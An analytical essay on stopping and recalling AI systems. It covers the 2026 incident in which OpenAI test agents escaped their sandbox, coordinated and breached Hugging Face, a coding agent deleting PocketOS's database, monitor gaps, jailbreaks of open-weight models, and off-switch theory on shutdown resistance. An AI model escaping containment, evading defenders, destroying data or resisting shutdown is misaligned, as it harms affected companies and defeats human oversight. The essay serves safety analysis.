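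The essay's main analogy for shutting down an AI is Altman's dismissal. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to fire him as chief executive, but the people around the board made it reverse the decision within a week. Money was one reason. Senior employees were about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure would have wrecked the deal.

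A reader commented that the essay had drawn the wrong lesson. The reader argued that people gave the board the benefit of the doubt at first and turned against it only when it became clear that it had no good reason. Switching off an AI would also work, in the reader's view, if there were a real reason to do it. The essay itself accepts that the board never gave a compelling explanation. The analogy is also imperfect because Altman could negotiate his own return and a chatbot cannot, though GPT-4o had thousands of users to campaign for it.

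The August 2025 reversal supports the essay's argument, since OpenAI gave in to its customers almost at once. But OpenAI had presented the removal as a product upgrade, so the episode is weak evidence about what it would do with a model it considered an immediate danger. The February retirement counts against the strongest version of the argument, because OpenAI finally gave up, despite the petitions, a model that had brought it many customers. By then OpenAI had successors it considered good enough, and few people still used GPT-4o. The lawsuits had also made the model expensive to keep, and the plaintiffs' lawyers claim credit for the decision.

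These incentives changed slowly. Users and the press had noticed the sycophancy by April 2025, but only OpenAI could withdraw the model from ChatGPT, and it did not do so permanently until ten months later. The plaintiffs say the danger began with the model's release in May 2024, twenty-one months before that withdrawal. Second Thoughts proposes giving the decision to an independent body with clear criteria set in advance, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failing rocket. It also proposes that companies rehearse the shutdown and keep such systems out of critical services.

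Platformer recommends that companies give at least several months' notice before removing any model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. In that case, users would have no time to adjust and the company might have no acceptable substitute. OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o under similar conditions in August 2025 but gave up within days.

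## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and how long it took to stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customers depended on the tests, so OpenAI faced none of the protest that had made GPT-4o hard to withdraw. Even so, it did not begin stopping them until eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and about 54 days after agents had first reached the internet without permission.

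The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that did most of the damage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation and counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages when they should have been working alone. About 700 of these joined the attack. Stopping the attack at its source therefore meant ending hundreds of separate runs.

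### Fifty-four days

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of the main events to the minute. The last column below shows how long each event happened before OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests, at 17:37 UTC on 19 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices forbidden access at about this time | 54 days |
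| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the tests, but they decide against a stop | 22 days |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 14 days |
| 7 July | The tests resume | 12 days |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | 8 days |
| 13 July | Last recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face | 6 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 days |
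| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A new alert reaches OpenAI | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 54 days cover more than the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that reached the internet in May were working on other tasks, and the runs that attacked Hugging Face began only in July. The delay may have made the later agents behave worse, because OpenAI was training the research model while agents had this unauthorised access. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits.

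Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own side first. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after staff had cut off network access, according to the technology company noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By then the agents had been inside for about two and a half days. A single cut-off was not enough because the agents rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

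Hugging Face's defenders may not deserve all the credit for stopping the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they do not know why. Based on noze's daily counts, the agents carried out about a quarter as many actions per hour on 13 July as on 11 July.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its network, but it could not control the models, which kept running on OpenAI's computers. Over the next six days, agents broke into OpenAI's research systems instead.

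OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that finally led staff to stop the tests was about unusual activity inside OpenAI and arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in California. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

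No government ordered either stop. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create the power to order one, but before 20 July no official could have known which company to order. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law. If neither company had disclosed it, officials might never have learned of it.

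### Why earlier warnings did not lead to a stop

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about these exchanges or their significance.

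On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted responders to suspicious activity inside the research network, and they correctly traced it to the security tests. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the tests. OpenAI has not explained the staff's reasoning. Since the tests required agents to attack software, signs of hacking may have looked normal.

A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, which forced OpenAI to act. On 5 July staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service without the known weakness. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July without having dealt with the agents' conduct. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

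The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI has not blamed staffing, but Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face also had trouble recognising the attack while it was under way. According to noze, several of its security tools produced warnings, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority.

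OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents, but it was not using them on these tests. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, which researchers call a chain of thought, and a second AI system can read this reasoning for signs of cheating or intrusion. OpenAI already monitored many of its main training runs and most of its employees' coding agents this way. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check the estimate, since OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope.

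OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much it blames itself. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have".

### Repairing the systems and recalling the model

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It checked its public models and published software and found no tampering. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a copy of a news report from The Register, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered fragments of test code across the servers, and staff struggled to tell these from tools that would let an intruder back in. Much of the work came from rebuilding systems from a clean copy wherever staff were in doubt.

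The same uncertainty made the investigation important. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions and analysed them with an open-weight AI model, because hosted models had refused the work. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists this kind of reconstruction and the mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked.

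OpenAI staff removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts, blocked the test from running anywhere in the company, and started a full rebuild of the compromised research cluster.

OpenAI then came close to a full recall of the research model. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the model and others derived from it. It also moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed. Only a small number of OpenAI employees had ever used the model, so conditions for a recall were close to ideal, but it still took ten days from the first stop to deal with the last known version.

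OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol differently. The public version was still on sale in late August, and OpenAI stressed that it runs with safeguards the tests did not include.

Although the test was internal and had no customers, the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

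### What nobody could take back

The agents both read and copied data. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol put private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site. Agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

In *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer reports finding two public repositories where agents had stored their tools along with stolen files. Its software listed 544 items and retrieved 510 of them, including credentials that still worked and details of Hugging Face's internal systems. Deleting the repositories would not remove every copy, because Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can still obtain them. The files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days, so outsiders may hold other stolen material too.

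Some of this harm is easier to contain than the rest. Hugging Face can make a stolen password useless by replacing it. HiddenLayer reported the credentials it found, including a database credential with no expiry date. Information about how internal systems fit together is harder to neutralise, because Hugging Face would have to redesign those systems.

The irreversible harm to customers seems to have been small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content. The datasets' names and files suggest that they held challenges and solutions for security tests like those the agents were taking. The harm was small partly because of what the agents were looking for. The agents had also obtained database credentials and access to the company's messaging system, which an attacker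 with other aims could have used to do far more harm.

An accident three months earlier happened much faster but was easier to repair. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had misinterpreted a routine task, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). No person could have noticed and intervened in that time.

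The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The outage lasted about thirty hours. Railway, the cloud company that stored the database, at first indicated that it could not recover the data or any backups. Within days it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway also extended its policy of waiting before it permanently deletes anything.

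PocketOS recovered because its data still existed somewhere after the agent deleted it. The rental companies got their records back, but they lost thirty hours of business. Hugging Face's private files still exist in places it does not control. A delay before permanent deletion helps a company recover deleted data, but it does nothing about files that have left the company's control.

### The thirty-minute rule

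On 27 June the tests continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop them. After the incident, OpenAI changed its procedure so that the most severe alerts from its monitors page researchers and security engineers at any hour. The responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false.

If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by 12:33 UTC, about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when responders correctly identified what was happening but misjudged how much it mattered. They might have dismissed the alert as a normal part of a hacking test. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on which behaviour OpenAI classes as severe. OpenAI is drawing up a list that will include attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination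 between agents. It also plans to specify who may stop a run and who may approve its restart.

Even thirty minutes is too long for some accidents. The agent at PocketOS finished its deletion in nine seconds. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time, and it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, which would have been useful against hundreds of agents. An automatic shutdown would remove the delay in reaching somebody at five on a Sunday morning, but it would still come too late to prevent a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS unless the monitor checked each dangerous action before the agent carried it out.

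OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for its monitors, and even a low rate could cause trouble. Suppose monitors read 50,000 runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert on one in 10,000. Staff would receive five false pages a day. If a real emergency happened once a year, they would see more than 1,800 false alarms for every real one, and would have good reason to expect the next page to be false too. Each false alarm would take staff time, and any that staff could not resolve within half an hour would also interrupt legitimate research. A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer interruptions but miss more real incidents.

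Errors do more harm when shutdown is automatic because nobody checks the alert first. Pausing a run does less damage than ending it because staff can resume it later. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity", but competitive pressure may make it less willing to accept slower research over time.

The thirty minutes also start only when a monitor notices something. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a trial of Anthropic's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of them in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. The agents in July were probably easier to catch, since HiddenLayer calls their activity "extremely noisy". Monitors may do worse against agents that leave fewer traces.

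A false alarm disrupts less when it stops only one request rather than a whole system. Axios also describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. But halting one agent would have achieved little in July, when hundreds of others could continue from what it had already shared.

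## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in deploying an AI system. The developer does not know who has downloaded the file or where they keep it, and it cannot delete a copy from someone else's computer. Even with a research model that only a few of its own staff had ever used, OpenAI needed ten days to deal with every known copy after the July incident.

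### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model controls access to it, and so can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, concludes that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases a model's weights, because people can share the files and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

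The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone who holds the weights can often train the refusals away. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

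Governments have little more power than developers to recall an open-weight model. A government can order a website to take a file down, but stopping the model everywhere would require finding every holder in every country, including those who run it offline. The main obstacle for holders is computing power, because the largest open models need several expensive processors, but this obstacle shrinks with time. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year.

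Theft has the same effect as publication. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can run, alter and copy it without the developer's safeguards. A thief also has good reason to keep quiet, so the developer may not learn that the weights were stolen.

### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a link to the complete package appeared on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server that Meta could have shut down.

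Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta began asking for their removal. Meta (2023) complained to GitHub on 20 March about one repository, llama-dl, and said that most of other users' copies of it also infringed its rights. GitHub therefore applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. Meta had noticed the leak quickly and had the legal standing to demand removals, but its notice affected only GitHub and could not delete files that people had already saved.

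In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). It has stayed in circulation, and a timeline in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture (Lambert, 2026), still links to a copy of the largest version in a Hugging Face repository called huggyllama.

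The leak was irreversible, but it did not necessarily do great harm. Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, so the leak evidently did not convince the company that open release was too dangerous.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, and it was openly available for about two years before its original page disappeared. Hugging Face, which hosted the page, had received an early takedown request over who owned the rights. In the *Legal issue(s)* thread, it only flagged the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request.

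A more serious objection came in December 2023, when researchers at Stanford reported that a dataset used to train the model and many others like it contained hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material. People were also using the model to make new abuse images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told PBS that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, with the aim of removing the model from "all but the darkest corners of the internet".

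Runway's page stayed up for another eight months, until late August 2024. It disappeared after safety researchers asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model, as they describe in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face said it had not removed the page, and Runway did not answer the researchers' questions. Users had downloaded the model from that page more than six million times in the previous month.

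The writers called the removal a triumph but found the model still on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. The model also returned to Hugging Face, where Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers a copy with the same hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from a file, as Runway's original. Comfy-Org says it keeps the model for testing older software. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* asked on a Hugging Face forum for access to the missing page, another user pointed to a different repository with the same content.

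The removal therefore did very little to hinder a determined user. Even a perfect recall would not have erased the abuse images people had already made, and new images of real victims harm those victims again.

### Withdrawals within hours or days

In 2024, Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it only a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they reposted it. 404 Media concluded that it "effectively can never be removed from the internet".

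In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns text into long recordings of speech with up to four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that people had used it in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose and that the company had removed the speech-generation code. Volunteers had already copied the project. The vibevoice-community (2025) page dates its backup to 4 September, the day before the announcement, and links to the weights of the larger model that Microsoft had taken down.

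Microsoft also had no obvious legal way to suppress these copies, since it had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the work. The volunteers even added unofficial code for further training, which lets users adapt the model to a new voice. Microsoft had less influence over how people used VibeVoice after the withdrawal than before it.

The same thing happened in July 2026 with Mage-Flow, a Microsoft model that makes and edits images. Microsoft (2026) published the weights on 22 July, and the official pages disappeared about a week later. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow*, a page offering an unaltered copy, states that the model needs at most about 20 gigabytes of memory, which a single high-end graphics card can provide. M-vdBerg offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks, but according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging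 Face*, other users responded to the removal by sharing mirrors and advising one another to back up the code.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has done so when a company built a model from data it had no right to use. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe it as a potent remedy and trace it to a 2019 order that Cambridge Analytica destroy algorithms derived from consumers' information.

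The best-documented case is Everalbum, a photo-storage company that used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. In January 2021, the FTC proposed a settlement that required Everalbum to delete within ninety days any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from the improperly obtained data. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022.

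Later settlements applied the remedy more widely. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete any models built on children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) said that the FTC might make deletion a standard penalty even when a company's use of algorithms was not the real issue. In 2023 the FTC sought similar terms from the education company Edmodo, from Amazon's camera business Ring and, in December, from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

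These orders punish a company by taking away what it gained from the data. World Privacy Forum argued that letting Everalbum keep its models would have been much like letting it keep the proceeds of its misconduct. A ninety-day deadline is acceptable for that purpose but far too slow for an emergency. The public evidence of deletion is the company's own report, and an outsider would struggle to prove that no backup survived.

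A deletion order works as a recall only while one party holds every copy of a model or knows everyone who does. Everalbum had no reason to give its models away because they were its own commercial property. If a regulator had ordered Meta to delete LLaMA in April 2023, Meta could have obeyed fully, but the copies other people had downloaded from the leak would have remained.

### How many months a restriction buys

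Even if a hosted model never leaks, other developers may publish the weights of an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

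Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score on its release in June, three days before the US government forced it offline. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that score when its weights came out on 4 November. Even if the government had never lifted its order, anyone in the world could have downloaded a model with a higher general score less than five months after Fable 5's release.

The government's concern was hacking, where the gap is wider. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cybersecurity index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. It was further behind on AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated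 company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests and does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning ability.

All these estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate how far behind open models are. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

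A few months can still be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model from April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

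Finding flaws during those months helps only if users receive the fixes in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the updates reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted in June that such fixes would help an attacker much, but with GLM-5.3 anyone can turn them into attacks for a modest sum.

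Restricting a hosted model therefore gives months to prepare, unless governments also restrain open models. In July 2026 US officials discussed doing so. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter, organised by the chip maker Nvidia, against any such limits. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic denied wanting a ban and proposed mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" (quoted in Iaso, 2026, *Anthropic posted cringe on main*). Iaso and Masnick both think this testing requirement would amount to a ban.

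Whether they are right depends on what the tests measure. The open models that AISI examined would probably fail a test that required them to keep their safeguards when users tried to remove them, but weaker open models could pass a test that measured only dangerous abilities. Both sides also had commercial interests, since Anthropic publishes no open weights and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. By September, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban would still have left the leading Chinese developers free to publish elsewhere, and even effective chip controls would not remove models that people already have.

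### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models cannot be recalled if they prove dangerous, but this permanence also protects people who rely on useful ones. One benefit AISI lists is that open models give users "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate". If users had held the weights, nobody could have taken GPT-4o away from them, and a decision in Washington could not have cut British organisations off from Fable 5 in June.

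Independence from large suppliers matters most to users those suppliers have little reason to serve. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers without a phone signal use a model on their handsets to diagnose diseased cassava leaves. Hugging Face (2026) adds that governments can train open models further on local data, under their own laws, and run them on domestic equipment.

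Open models are also cheaper to use. One long run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers benefit from the lower prices as much as anyone else. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of AISI's own work on understanding what happens inside models.

Hugging Face's experience in July shows how open models can help with defence. Hosted models refused its forensic work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did the work on the company's own computers, so the company did not have to send the stolen credentials in the records to anyone else. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safeguards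 on hosted models.

A supplier of hosted models could meet part of this need by approving investigators in advance, as Anthropic did with the defenders who used Mythos. Hugging Face would then have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send sensitive records to another company during an attack and depend on a supplier that a government could cut off. These are strong reasons to have capable open models, but having them does not require developers to publish every model as soon as it exists.

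### Deciding before release

A developer cannot correct an open-weight release afterwards, so it has to check the model first. One method is staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and looks for problems before each one. In a 2023 paper listed in Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), Irene Solaiman treats openness as a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. A developer might begin with outside testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if months of use reveal nothing alarming.

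Developers must offer a model as a hosted service before they release its files. Meta limited LLaMA to approved researchers but gave them the files, and a single leak made the release permanent. Microsoft discovered the misuse of VibeVoice within eleven days. If it had first offered the model only as a hosted service for a month, it could probably have seen similar misuse while it could still withdraw the model. Waiting does delay access for users who need to run the model privately or offline.

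A second method is to estimate a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. By that standard, Amazon's Ergo was easier to justify in December than Kimi K3.1 Pro had been in November, because a stronger open model was already available. The comparison has to cover the particular danger, since two models with similar general scores can differ greatly in how much they help with hacking or biology. A hosted model with working safeguards also gives an attacker less help than an open model of the same ability, so publishing the open one can still add risk.

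Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the best one already available does. A developer could reasonably call each release a minor change, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A test of added risk therefore needs either a fixed upper limit or a baseline that does not move with each release.

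Some precautions remain more effective than others after a model is published. Stability AI, which had funded Stable Diffusion 1.5, says it filtered the training data for its later models. Filtering removes harmful material before a model can learn from it. AISI lists methods in training, safeguarding, auditing and access that could reduce the risk of open models, especially in combination, but warns that no current approach guarantees safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which several AISI staff co-wrote, treats managing these risks as unfinished technical work.

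## Whether a capable AI system would accept being switched off

So far, slow decisions and surviving copies have been the main obstacles to stopping a model. A more capable system could add another by acting to keep itself running. In experiments, some current models have interfered with shutdown or ignored requests to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports overall rates of 0.8% to 3.6%. An older theoretical debate is about whether systems more powerful than today's would have a reason to resist shutdown, and whether designers could remove that reason without making the systems useless.

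### Why almost any goal could be a reason to stay on

In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from turning it off. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it would give a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that a nine-year-old nephew easily explained this to friends, yet very smart people kept arguing against it.

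*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who reasons that a sufficiently intelligent robot sent to fetch coffee will understand that it cannot deliver the coffee if someone switches it off first. Disabling the switch therefore becomes a step towards fetching the coffee. The robot does not need to fear death to do this, and words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe only how it behaves.

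The argument assumes that the system chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal, knows that people can switch it off, and has some way of preventing them. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an example of a system without that knowledge or power, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. That might not be true of an agent with internet access and a good understanding of the world.

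For a system to have a reason to resist shutdown, staying on must also help it achieve its goal. Staying on helps with fetching coffee or curing cancer, but a system whose goal was to shut down would gain nothing by resisting, so Russell limits the claim to "more or less any definite objective".

Finally, the argument holds only if nothing else the system pursues outweighs the benefit of staying on. Russell's robot resists because coffee is all it values. A robot that also valued doing what its owner asked might let the owner switch it off before it had finished making the coffee. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

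### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) explores what kind of goal would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. It describes a robot whose only aim is to serve a person but which is unsure what that person wants. The robot can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing its plan and leaving the person free to stop it.

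Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a box of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them away is worth +10, and a 40% chance that they are precious, in which case throwing them away is worth −10. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while switching itself off is worth 0.

If the robot defers to an owner who always judges correctly, the owner lets it throw away worthless papers and stops it from throwing away precious ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner knows whether the papers are worthless and the robot doesn't.

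Real owners make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. This exceeds the 2 that the robot gets by bypassing the switch only if e is below 0.4. An owner who decided by coin toss would be wrong half the time, so deferring would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

The result also depends on the robot's confidence. The table keeps the same stakes of +10 and −10.

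| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Robot defers if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No error rate makes deferring better |

In this example, the robot defers only while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and expects to lose by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake.

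It is sometimes sensible for an AI system not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Suppose 99% of its actions are good, but its designers have made it believe that only 60% are. If its owner errs in 20% of cases, the robot will defer to the owner, and each decision will be worth 7.9 on average instead of the 9.8 it would have been worth had the robot acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

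Later work found other ways deference can fail. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI system might not value learning what people want. Even if it did, it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences from their decisions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* considers systems that have information their users lack. Such a system sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the user is perfectly rational, because the user can still decide badly without the relevant facts. Letting the system and the user communicate a little can make the system defer less often.

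Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn the person's wishes from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act. More fundamentally, the robot in the game starts with the goal of serving the person, so the game gives no reason to think that a system whose training has given it some other goal would accept being switched off.

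### Thornley's shutdown problem

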